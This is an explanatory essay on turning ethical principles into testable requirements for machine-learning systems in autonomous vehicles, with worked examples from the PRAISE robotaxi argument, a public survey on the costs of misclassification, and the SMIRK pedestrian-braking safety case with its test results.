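# Ethical principles as technical requirements for machine learning in autonomous vehicles

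## Principles, requirements and the people a driving system relies on

The software that steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving vehicle has learned much of its behaviour from data. Governments, expert groups and companies have published ethical principles for this software: the vehicle should be transparent, someone should be accountable for what it does, it should obey the law, and humans should oversee it. To apply such a principle, engineers have to turn it into a technical requirement, a statement precise enough that a particular vehicle can pass or fail it. This is harder with machine learning than with ordinary software. The task also concerns people, because a driving system depends on workers who label its training data, drivers who supervise it and staff who assist it remotely.

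### How a learned driving system works

Driving systems start with data from sensors. Cameras supply images, radar measures the distance and speed of objects with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. In the traditional design, software then processes the data in stages. Perception finds and classifies the objects around the vehicle, such as a cyclist twenty metres ahead or a parked van. Prediction estimates where each will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering and braking commands. Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) divide the work slightly differently in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, a report from the European Commission's research centre. Their five parts are localisation, scene understanding, path planning, control and user interaction, and they find that AI plays a fundamental role in all of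 them.

A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. To train a pedestrian detector, engineers feed a neural network a very large number of images in which people have marked the pedestrians. The network outputs a guess for each image, a program measures how far the guess is from the marked answer, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After many rounds the detector may work very well, but what it has learned is stored in the weights, which an engineer cannot read like a written rule.

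In an end-to-end system, one learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* gives the example of EMMA, a research model from the robotaxi company Waymo. EMMA takes in camera images, a route command such as "turn left" and the vehicle's recent motion, and outputs a series of waypoints for the vehicle to follow.

Waymo's vehicles on the road use a more mixed design. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the model fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, while a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, deals with rare and complicated scenes. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows both parts feeding a decoder that outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar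 than people think* classes this as a hybrid, close in some respects to what Tesla and Wayve describe. Waymo's fast component still produces a list of objects, so a tester can check whether it detected a child, which isn't possible when a model outputs only waypoints.

Nobody can tell from a written specification how a learned component will behave. A reviewer can trace each line of a conventional speed limiter to a sentence in its specification, but a pedestrian detector has no such sentence, because nobody can define in terms of pixels everything that counts as a pedestrian, including a man in a wheelchair, a child half hidden by a van and a woman in carnival costume. The training examples take the place of that definition. If they include few wheelchairs, the gap does not appear in the code, and a reviewer will find it only by searching the data or testing the detector on wheelchair users.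 Retraining adds to the problem because new examples can change the detector's output on unrelated images. Fernández Llorca and Gómez therefore hold that after any substantial change to an AI component, the vehicle must meet all the safety requirements again and may need new tests. Waymo (2026) takes a similar view of its own product, arguing that a company that will "develop and go" misses the evaluation and safety governance that the driving model needs around it.

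### Who is driving

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, sets out the usual scale for dividing the work between human and machine. It splits driving into steering and speed control, watching the road and responding to it, and the "fallback", which is the response when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it was designed for.

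| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | n/a |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | User who must be ready to take over | Limited |
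| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Systems below it provide driver assistance: they may steer and brake, but the human in the driver's seat remains the driver and must supervise. A system above it is an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. These conditions are called its operational design domain and can include road types, weather, speeds and hours of the day. When a trip cannot safely continue, a Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without human help. This is a stable state, such as a stop at the roadside. (UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead.) Božović (2026),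 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, puts Waymo's cars at Level 4. Automatic emergency braking may contain a learned pedestrian detector, but it falls outside the scale because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role.

People often mistake SAE International's levels of driving automation for grades of quality, which SAE warns against. Levels are "assigned, rather than measured", based on what the manufacturer says it designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify them. Under this scheme, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for taking over. The scheme imposes no requirements, so a regulator can learn from the label "Level 4" who is supposed to be driving, but not how well the system drives.

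### Two lists of principles

For what a system ought to do, European discussions usually start from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Its High-Level Expert Group on AI drew up seven requirements for AI of every kind:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone can oversee the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan.
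3. Privacy and data governance: this includes the quality and integrity of the data.
4. Transparency: people can trace and understand decisions, and know the system's limits.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.
6. Societal and environmental well-being.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms have a way to seek redress.

The group called these "requirements", a word that an engineer would probably have kept for something narrower.

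*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), by another expert group of the Commission, covers only road vehicles and makes 20 recommendations to manufacturers, policymakers and researchers. The first six concern safety and risk. Vehicles should reduce physical harm, and their makers should prove it against an objective baseline. Designers should allow for inattention and misuse, and tests on open roads need clear standards. Lawmakers should reconsider traffic rules and examine when a vehicle may break one. Pedestrians and cyclists should get the same level of protection as other road users, even if vehicles must behave differently around them. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate a vehicle's exact behaviour in unavoidable crashes, and asked that this behaviour follow from a continuous, fair distribution of risk.

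Recommendations 7 to 15 are about data and algorithms. Four deal with privacy: informed consent, choices beyond "take it or leave it", protection for groups whose data a vehicle collects together, and notice to passers-by. The rest call for service without discrimination, audits of algorithms, open access to valuable datasets such as crash data, more transparent algorithmic decisions, and a public informed enough to question the technology. The final five recommendations concern responsibility. Everyone involved should know their obligations and work in a culture that takes them seriously. They should be able to explain what a vehicle did and their own part in it. Blame should be assigned fairly, without impunity or scapegoats, and victims should receive compensation.

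Bonnefon and colleagues meant these recommendations to be actionable. A manufacturer can use them to decide which issues to examine, but they are less useful for judging when it has done enough. The first recommendation comes closest to engineering because it calls for a baseline and "coherent metrics" of road safety, but it does not specify either.

### From principle to test

The same gap exists in AI more generally. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) counted more than 70 documents of AI principles from the previous three years and found growing agreement on what ethical AI should aspire to, but little guidance on how to build it. The High-Level Expert Group followed its guidelines with a checklist in 2020, but developers use it to assess their own work. A year later, Fernández Llorca and Gómez wrote that research and policy still had to determine the overall metrics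 and thresholds for automated vehicles.

Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *AI4People*, tried to close the gap for carmakers by turning "human agency and oversight" into rules about overriding the system. Up to Level 3, the driver should be able to override at any time. At Level 4, the driver should be able to do so only when this does not undermine the vehicle's safety mechanisms, and at Level 5 the vehicle needs no override. A tester could use much of this. But Lütge and colleagues found no agreement on how many seconds a driver needs to take back control comfortably, so they set no figure and asked each company to document and justify its own, which means two companies could justify very different figures.

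A testable requirement specifies what a system must do, with a measure, a threshold, the conditions that apply and a way to check compliance. Anyone who tries to rewrite an ethical principle in this form soon sees how much the two differ.

> The vehicle shall be transparent.

No vehicle could fail a requirement to be transparent that doesn't specify to whom or about what. The High-Level Expert Group split transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues* describes traceability as documenting the data, the labelling, the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that people can find out why a decision was wrong. An engineer might address only the documentation of decisions.

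> The automated driving system shall keep a record of its decisions.

A system that stored one line a day would comply. The engineer has to say which decisions, and what a complete record contains.

> Whenever the vehicle brakes harder than 4 m/s², the system shall store the position, class and predicted path of every detected object, and the vehicle's planned path, from ten seconds before the braking to five seconds after.

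This supplies a measure, the share of hard-braking events with a complete record. It still lacks a threshold, conditions and a check.

> The system shall store this record for at least 99% of such events in all weather and light conditions within the operational design domain. It passes the check if an independent tester triggers 299 events spread across those conditions and finds a complete record of every one.

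The figures are invented for the example, but 299 follows from the 99% threshold. If the system saved complete records only 99% of the time, the chance of 299 in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. A system at or below 99% would therefore pass less than one time in twenty, provided the events are independent and resemble those on the road, which is an optimistic assumption for a test track. A stricter threshold of 99.9% would require 2,995 events without a miss.

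Engineers use verification to check whether a system meets such a requirement, and validation to check whether the requirement is the right one. The last draft could pass verification but fail validation badly, because only hard braking triggers a recording. A vehicle that never detects a pedestrian does not brake, so the crash that investigators would most want to reconstruct might leave no record. The draft also relies on a list of detected objects, which an end-to-end model may not produce. Even a corrected draft would cover only a small part of what the expert group meant by transparency. For example, it would not give passengers an explanation of why the car stopped.

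Driving tests have the same problem. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) recommends evaluating each function, and the vehicle's overall behaviour, in simulation, on closed tracks and in real traffic. Scenario tests can give assurance about common situations, but data on rare ones are scarce, and manufacturers may tune a vehicle to pass scenarios they know in advance without making it any safer elsewhere. The Forum therefore wants authorities to keep updating and randomising the scenarios.

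No single test can establish whether a vehicle is safe enough, so developers combine their test results into a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ethical claims can take a similar form, as in the PRAISE argument that a robotaxi service is ethically acceptable.

### The people in the system

Before the vehicle drives, annotators label sensor data, often with the help of software, for example by drawing a box around a pedestrian and assigning it the class "pedestrian". Learned components are trained on these labels, and testers use labels of the same kind as the reference for scoring them. Mistakes in the reference labels are hard to catch. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian whom the detector finds, the test records a false alarm, and if both miss the pedestrian, it records no error. The European lists cover annotation under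 data governance and traceability, separately from human oversight, although annotators probably shape a detector's behaviour more than anyone who monitors it later.

Supervisors sit in the vehicle while it drives. They must watch the system and step in when it errs, so their input enters at the end of the chain, through the steering wheel and pedals. SAE International reserves the verb "supervise" for drivers using Level 1 and 2 features, but a test driver in a Level 4 prototype does much the same job, and the prototype is still Level 4. The rule "a human shall supervise" is vague in the same way as "the vehicle shall be transparent", because it sets no measure of attention and no time limit for the human to react.

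Remote assistants work outside the vehicle and help only when it meets a situation it cannot manage. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that stops for an object too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In another example, the assistant supplies a new path around roadworks. The assistant helps with perception in the first example and with planning in the second, but the ADS still performs the whole driving task in both. In remote driving, by contrast, a person outside the vehicle steers, brakes or accelerates it in real time. Under SAE's definitions, an assistant who mistakes a solid object for an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed is therefore not driving it, even if it hits the object.

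## An argument that a robotaxi service is ethically acceptable

Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and UN law now requires one for automated driving systems. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics as a whole. Developers can use its template, PRAISE, to argue that a particular system is ethically acceptable in a particular place, and critics can use it to look for weak points. The worked example is a hypothetical robotaxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations in an area five miles wide.

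### From one claim to four principles

PRAISE is a tree of claims. The main claim is at the top, the narrower claims below support it, and each branch should end in evidence such as test results or interviews. This support is "defeasible", meaning that new evidence can overturn it.

The argument's top claim is that using the robotaxi for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. Drawing on the social contract tradition in philosophy, Porter and colleagues define the service as ethically acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". A protest by taxi drivers would refute the claim only if they had a reasonable objection, such as losing their work without compensation.

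Four principles from medical ethics supply the main branches.

| Principle | Claim about the service | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | It benefits identified groups | Easier travel for passengers, cleaner air for residents |
| Non-maleficence | It causes no unjustified harm | Control of risks from collisions, cameras and biased training data |
| Respect for human autonomy | It does not unduly constrain people's control over their lives | Passengers can give informed consent |
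| Justice | It distributes benefits, remaining risks and constraints equitably | Retraining for taxi drivers who lose work |

The justice argument directly supports the top claim, and the arguments for the other three principles support the justice argument. For each of those three, the developer fills in a matrix that records how the service affects passengers, pedestrians, residents, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. The three matrices are then compared in the justice argument. If one group bears risk without any benefit, or gets very little benefit and no compensation, the developer must change the service. If that is impossible, Porter and colleagues would not deploy it. The next step is to check whether the service might entrench existing inequalities, for instance by forcing low-income residents to go further for affordable transport.

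In the last step, a multidisciplinary team and representatives of the affected groups discuss the remaining issues. They go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and technical or legal facts until everyone can endorse the distribution without an unpalatable compromise. The philosopher John Rawls called this procedure "reflective equilibrium". Residents might agree to the robotaxis on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if pollution exceeds an agreed threshold.

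Transparency has only a supporting role in PRAISE, although the European Commission's expert group listed it as a separate requirement. It covers both how the vehicle works and what its developers decided, in line with the IEEE 7001 standard, and it gives people the information they need to check the other claims. Porter and colleagues don't count it as a core principle because it can also cause harm. A developer can hide an important fact in a mass of detail, or use information about passengers against them.

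### What passengers and operators must know and be able to do

The human autonomy branch splits into rational control, which concerns people's beliefs and choices, and physical control over the vehicle. Under rational control, the service must not deceive or unduly nudge people, must respond to considerations they would endorse, and must let them give informed consent or opt out. A passenger alone at night, for example, might not endorse a routing system that stops to pick up a drunk stag party. Getting consent from each pedestrian is impractical, so Porter and colleagues accept a trustworthy regulator's consent on pedestrians' behalf.

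For physical control, the relevant people must be able to stop or avoid a malfunctioning robotaxi. They need enough time, knowledge and skill to intervene, and controls within reach. Where manual override is impossible, the vehicle should stop safely by itself. The published tree ends there, and it includes little about evidence for rational control and nothing about evidence for physical control. A developer would have to continue it, perhaps as in the following example, which uses invented thresholds.

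| Claim | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| The app does not unduly steer passengers' choices | Offer the same trips with and without a preselected option, compare the choices, and ask passengers whether they stand by them |
| The car responds to considerations passengers endorse | Agree rules with passengers on matters such as shared rides, then check trip logs for violations |
| Passengers know what they are consenting to | Question 300 new passengers after they accept the terms: at least 95% know that nobody is driving, what the cameras record and how to stop the car |
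| Passengers can stop the car | Ask passengers to stop it without prior practice: at least 95% in every group, including blind passengers and wheelchair users, succeed within five seconds |
| Remote operators know what is wrong | Show operators recorded alerts: they name the hazard, and what the car will do if nobody answers, in at least 98% of cases |
| Remote operators can act in time | Run simulator trials with realistic video delay and several cars calling at once: 99% of correct responses arrive before the car's deadline |
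| The car stops safely if nobody acts | Cut the connection in every type of road and weather the service covers: the car reaches a minimal risk condition each time |

If a remote operator needs ten seconds to understand a scene and respond, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 139 metres before it gets help. Requesting help when fog blinds its sensors is therefore too late, so the car must either predict the problem well ahead or stop without waiting for an answer. Porter and colleagues suggest that the car should perhaps stop safely before it hands control to a passenger or remote operator, so that these people don't become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for events they could barely influence.

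They also describe an alert warning the operator that the car will make an emergency stop unless its sensor data stop getting worse or a human takes control. In SAE International's terms, an operator who then steers the car is driving remotely. A remote assistant who only answers queries from the car needs different knowledge, and a developer would have to test the two jobs separately.

Even if the service passed every test, it would remain open whether the remaining constraints are "undue", which Porter and colleagues call a question for debate. If 5% of passengers can't stop the car within five seconds, somebody has to decide whether that is tolerable. Somebody must also decide whose interests to include in the matrices. Porter and colleagues ask whether to include miners, factory workers and the people who label training images, and warn that a narrow scope can amount to "wilful myopia".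 The scope matters for machine learning because a service could treat its passengers and neighbours well while relying on badly paid annotators abroad.

### From a motive to a design decision

In the UK, developers must make a system's overall risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Menon and Alexander (2019), in *A Safety-Case Approach to the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that several designs can satisfy this rule while exposing different people to danger. For example, more sensitive object detection makes a car less likely to miss someone but more likely to brake for something that isn't there. Developers who choose between such designs make an ethical decision, often without recording it. Menon and Alexander want them to record it and tell the public, especially if a design puts passengers' safety before that of pedestrians.

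Their process in the revised manuscript runs alongside ordinary development:

1. Check that the developers follow a professional code of ethics.
2. Identify the legal, social and ethical norms where the vehicle will drive, which differ between a motorway and a street outside a school.
3. State the ethics that the vehicle's behaviour should reflect, express them as a "risk profile", which sets out how to trade one risk against another, and derive safety and design requirements from it.
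4. Build the vehicle to those requirements.
5. Test it against them, and return to step 3 if it fails.
6. Monitor its behaviour on the road, including anything it learns after deployment, and return to step 2 if this conflicts with the stated ethics.
7. Withdraw the vehicle when a better system replaces it or its use is no longer justified.

Most of the translation happens in step 3. An earlier manuscript by Menon and Alexander gives ten risk profiles with examples, three of which concern how readily the vehicle reacts to a possible object.

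| Developers' aim | Risks to reduce first | Design decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents, to protect the company's reputation | The most likely ones | Steadier driving, at the cost of missing an object on rare occasions |
| Fewer fatal accidents, for insurance reasons | The most severe ones | More sensitive detection, at the cost of more false alarms |
| Fewer economically disadvantaged people in accidents | The highest ones, and those to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Priority for detecting pedestrians, at the cost of false alarms and erratic driving |

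Concern for reputation and insurance are both self-interested motives, but they push detection in opposite directions, while insurance and social justice push it in the same direction. An inspector therefore could not infer the motive from the vehicle's behaviour. Menon and Alexander deliberately allow selfish motives in the argument so that developers will state their real ones, then require them to justify the resulting ethics against public norms. A company may still be reluctant to record that it accepted some missed objects to protect its reputation.

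The method leaves developers to choose the aim, the profile and the evidence for each claim. Menon and Alexander call the choice of profile a complex question. The revised manuscript omits the ten profiles and leaves constructing representative ones to future work. Neither version specifies how much more sensitive the detection should be.

### Asking the public which mistakes are worse

In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) tried to get that setting from the public. They worked with a neural network that gives each pixel of a camera image a probability for every class, such as road or human. Software normally picks the most probable class, so a pixel rated 51% "road" and 49% "human" becomes road. This rule minimises the number of mistakes, but it treats missing a person as no worse than detecting one who isn't there.

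A cost-based rule gives each type of mistake its own weight:

> Choose the class k with the lowest value of Σⱼ C(k,j) × p(j|x).

Here x is the image data, p(j|x) is the probability that the true class is j, and C(k,j) is the cost of answering k when the true class is j, which is zero for a correct answer. The sum is the expected cost of answering k.

In an invented example with two classes, the network assigns a probability of 7% to "human" and 93% to "road". The penalty is 100 for mistaking a human for road and 5 for mistaking road for a human, which could make the car brake for no reason.

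- The expected cost of answering "road" is 100 × 0.07 = 7.
- The expected cost of answering "human" is 5 × 0.93 = 4.65.

The software outputs "human", although "road" is far more probable. With these costs, it does so whenever the probability of a human exceeds 5 ÷ (5 + 100), or about 4.8%.

Chan and colleagues ran an online survey from June 2019 to November 2020 to measure how bad people consider different classification errors. In total, 520 people gave 5,045 answers. Each participant saw street scenes with one object highlighted and rated how bad it would be if the car mistook it for something else. The scale ran from 1, as bad as confusing a car with a bus, to 1,000,000, or "fatal", with each step ten times the previous one. The objects fell into six broad classes: driveable surfaces, non-driveable surfaces, static objects, information such as signs, humans, and dynamic objects. The survey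 randomly assigned participants to answer as a passenger in the car or as someone outside it.

People answering as outsiders assigned an average cost of about 324,000 to mistaking a human for driveable road, while those answering as passengers assigned about 55,000. Women's average was about 447,000 and men's about 40,000. Chan and colleagues tested these differences by shuffling the group labels a million times. Only 0.52% of the shuffles produced a larger difference than the one between outsiders and passengers, and none produced a larger difference than the one between women and men. These figures probably overstate the certainty, because the test treats answers as independent even though each participant gave nearly ten on average.

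They then applied each group's costs to the same trained network and counted the people it overlooked, meaning those for whom it detected at most half their pixels. They counted only people within the car's braking distance, which they took as 46.5 metres at 50 km/h and 20.6 metres at 30 km/h.

| Source of the costs | Overlooked, 50 km/h | Overlooked, 30 km/h | Pixels marked "human" that were human |
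|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, all mistakes equal | 745 (18.9%) | 90 (11.0%) | 88.2% |
| Answering as passengers | 534 (13.5%) | 77 (9.4%) | 85.0% |
| Answering as outsiders | 607 (15.4%) | 82 (10.0%) | 86.2% |
| Women | 599 (15.2%) | 81 (9.9%) | 86.0% |
| Men | 550 (13.9%) | 79 (9.7%) | 85.6% |

With every survey group's judgments of how bad each error is, the network overlooked fewer people than with the standard rule. But it overlooked more people with outsiders' judgments than with passengers', and more with women's than with men's, even though outsiders and women had judged it worse to mistake a human for road. (The paper's total of 2,394 people within the longer distance doesn't fit its percentages, which imply about 3,940.)

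This happens because only the ratios between costs affect the rule, and these groups also gave higher costs to mistakes in the other direction. In the invented example, suppose a more cautious person raises the cost of missing a human from 100 to 1,000 and the cost of a false alarm from 5 to 100. The software now chooses "human" only when the probability of a human is above 100 ÷ (100 + 1,000), or 9.1%, so it classifies the 7% case as road. The new costs protect pedestrians less, although the person who chose them wanted to protect pedestrians more.

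Chan and colleagues think that participants probably did not foresee this effect. 412 participants rated the survey's difficulty 3.04 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant "challenging", and some wrote that they struggled with the scale or with imagining how an AI sees. Those answering as outsiders had to imagine standing in the street while looking at a picture taken from a car. The participants were also volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in self-driving cars.

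Using the passengers' costs improved detection, but it also raised the share of pixels labelled "human" that were not human from 11.8% to 15.0%. Chan and colleagues suggest that this increase might be acceptable, but a test on still images can't show how often a car would brake unnecessarily. According to the paper's industry comments, safety depends on the whole vehicle, and its path planner might correct some errors of perception.

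### Tidy arguments and missing thresholds

A developer could complete every branch of an ethics argument and still reach a false conclusion. For example, the developer might support a claim of informed consent with evidence that every passenger pressed "I agree" in the app. The diagram would then look finished even if hardly anyone had read the terms. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) illustrates the general problem with a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The safety case sets out its argument step by step, but the argument remains incomplete because of its "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a step.

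Porter and colleagues reply that an explicit argument is easier to challenge, and insist that nobody should use PRAISE as a checklist. They want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented in the final discussion, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep powerful parties from dominating it. They also respond to the critic Munn, who calls ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. PRAISE defines its terms, has a place for trade-offs and can include detailed work on datasets, which answers much of his complaint. Their response to the charge that principles are toothless is weaker, because it depends on regulators building ethical frameworks into their approval decisions.

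None of this helps much if the developer alone selects the evidence. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Waymo staff describe a separate check for safety cases that examines the credibility of the arguments, the evidence and the implementation. An ethics case would need a similar check, probably a stricter one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that discussions of AI safety and ethics often deal with harms whose severity is "inferred rather than observed". Investigators can examine a collision, but an undue nudge leaves no physical evidence. Using a respected term such as "safety case" does not replace that check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for the alignment of advanced AI because they take the term from safety-critical industries but depart significantly from those industries' practice.

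PRAISE has had little testing, none of it on roads. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, 2023) reports interim findings from applying it to Dora, an AI system that talks to patients by telephone. This drew attention to an unexpected risk to clinicians' autonomy. The result is encouraging because Porter and colleagues had said that an effective framework should uncover issues that other methods miss, although it is unclear whether another method would have missed this one. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page lists Dora as its example of PRAISE in use and has no driving example. York researchers have since made PRAISE one of three foundations of a broader safety argument called BIG, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*. *E-LENS* (2025) also proposes assurance cases for AI ethics, but it starts from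 users' own ethical requirements and a standard method of hazard analysis instead of a fixed set of principles.

The lack of thresholds is harder to answer. "Respect human autonomy" doesn't imply five seconds or 95%, and "pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users", a rule from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, gives no number either. Chan and colleagues argue that the German rule appears to require minimising risk but actually involves a trade-off, since a car that brakes at every shadow would be useless. Porter and colleagues concede most of this objection. They name the lack of defined measurement methods as their main practical limitation, and leave thresholds such as the one for air quality for the parties to negotiate. In their earlier manuscript, Menon and Alexander accept that nobody can show a vehicle to be "100% ethical" and ask for compliance only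 as far as is reasonably practicable, which also requires judgement.

Software can use the survey's numbers directly, but an average of people's opinions may still be a bad standard. Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor reject using their survey's average in a real car. They acknowledge that following the majority can lead to discrimination against vulnerable minorities. Their six classes also put a wheelchair user and a jogger under "human", so no participant could ask for extra protection for either. They suggest that future surveys use finer classes and bird's-eye maps that show participants which pedestrians the car would overlook because of their answers.

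## Requirements for a pedestrian detector in an emergency-braking system

For one narrow driving function, engineers have published the thresholds that arguments about ethics usually lack. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, give a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a system that brakes a car automatically when it is about to hit a pedestrian. Their code, training images and test records are public. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its operational design domain is deliberately minimal: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The human remains the driver. (Borg and colleagues place SMIRK at Level 1, although SAE International leaves emergency braking off its scale.)

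Radar tracks whatever is ahead of the car. If it predicts a collision in less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network called YOLOv5, which draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A "safety cage" then checks the detection. Its main part is a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses the picture of the object and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds objects badly if they are unlike those in its training data, so a large difference between the picture and the copy marks the object as an anomaly. The cage also applies simple rules, for example that a pedestrian must be on the ground. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes at full force.

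The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe as a process combined with reusable patterns of argument. It has six stages:

1. Establish which of the system's safety requirements depend on the learned component.
2. Turn these into requirements on the component's performance and robustness.
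3. Specify and collect the data for training and testing.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on the training.
6. Install it in the complete system and test that.

Each stage produces part of the argument. Altogether AMLAS calls for 34 items of evidence, from a description of the road environment to a log of erroneous behaviour.

### From two hazards to six limits

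Borg and colleagues identified two hazards in a workshop. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which can also be fatal and which the driver has no chance to counteract. A system that braked for everything would never miss a pedestrian, so the safety requirement has to cover both hazards. The requirement is therefore that SMIRK shall brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

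The "if" condition requires the learned component to identify the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. The "only if" condition requires it to reject objects that do not resemble the training data. Six performance requirements set numerical targets.

| What the tester measures | Limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected | At least 93% | Within 80 m |
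| Pedestrians missed | At most 7% | Within 50 m |
| False detections per image | At most 0.1% | Within 80 m |
| Sequences of five images with no more than one miss | At least 99% | Within 80 m |
| Error in the pedestrian's position | At most 50 cm | Within 80 m |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second | n/a |

Consecutive misses have their own limit because an average miss rate does not distinguish them from scattered ones. At ten images per second, one missed image delays detection by a tenth of a second, but five in a row delay it by half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost ten metres.

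Under four robustness requirements, the component must also work in every situation within the operational design domain, whatever the pedestrian's pose, size or appearance. These requirements have no thresholds of their own. The one on pose covers only upright people, so someone lying in the road is outside the specification.

### Requirements on the data

A specification for a learned detector has to cover its data as well as its performance. Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements under four headings.

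| Heading | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Relevant | Images show the road from the car's own camera position, in conditions and with objects that can occur in the operational design domain |
| Complete | Images cover every type of pedestrian in the domain, speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, all viewing angles, distances from 10 to 100 m and partly hidden people |
| Balanced | Samples of each class ensure fairness by gender and age, and include things that are not pedestrians |
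| Accurate | Every pedestrian has a correct label and a box that encloses the whole body and is at most 10% too large in any dimension |

Accurate labels were easy to produce because the simulator sets each pedestrian's position. People have to label real images, and they disagree and make mistakes.

Borg and colleagues address the ethical principle of fairness under "balanced", citing the European Commission's 2019 guidelines. They set no figure for what would "ensure" fairness, so they compared their data with Swedish statistics. Children make up 12.5% of the pedestrians in the data, adult men 50% and adult women 37.5%. In fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, the shares were 12%, 57% and 31%. The team raised the share of women to reduce possible gender bias. Using all pedestrian accidents as the baseline, fatal or not, would have given a different target, since people under 20 were 27%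 of those casualties.

These percentages also describe only eight computer-generated figures: four men, three women and a boy. The team divided the figures among the data sets so that it could test the detector on figures it was not trained on. The training images contain two men and one woman in casual or office clothes. The boy and a construction worker appear only in the final verification. The data as a whole therefore include children, as required, but the training images do not.

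### Test results

Engineers from a company that had not developed the model carried out the final verification. They used 208,884 images, nearly all showing a businesswoman, the boy or the construction worker. The rest included cubes and pyramids, which stood in for harmless objects.

| Measure | Limit as written | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
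| Missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | **0.21%** | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | **2.3%** |

On its own, the detector exceeded the limit on false detections when tested on new figures and shapes, although the developers had chosen its confidence threshold (the score above which it reports a pedestrian) to meet that limit on the development data. About half the false detections were pyramids. Most of the others were children whom the network had found but drawn inaccurate boxes around. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between the drawn box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover, so many of these detections counted as false even though braking would have been right.

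The cage rejected all the pyramids, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and the share of sequences with repeated misses rose to 2.3%. Borg and colleagues count this requirement as met because their results table uses a limit of 3%, but the requirement is written for 99% of sequences, which allows repeated misses in only 1%. Neither version meets all four limits as written.

The detector met the requirements for position accuracy and processing speed. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and it took at most about a twentieth of a second to process an image.

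Tests of the complete system used 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with another object. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking barely slowed it. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 m/s before impact. SMIRK never braked for the other objects, either in the original 13 scenarios or when the testers repeated them with random changes of up to 10%. That is only 26 tests, and a system that braked for one harmless object in ten would pass them all about 6.5% of the time (0.9²⁶) if the tests were independent.

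### What an average can hide

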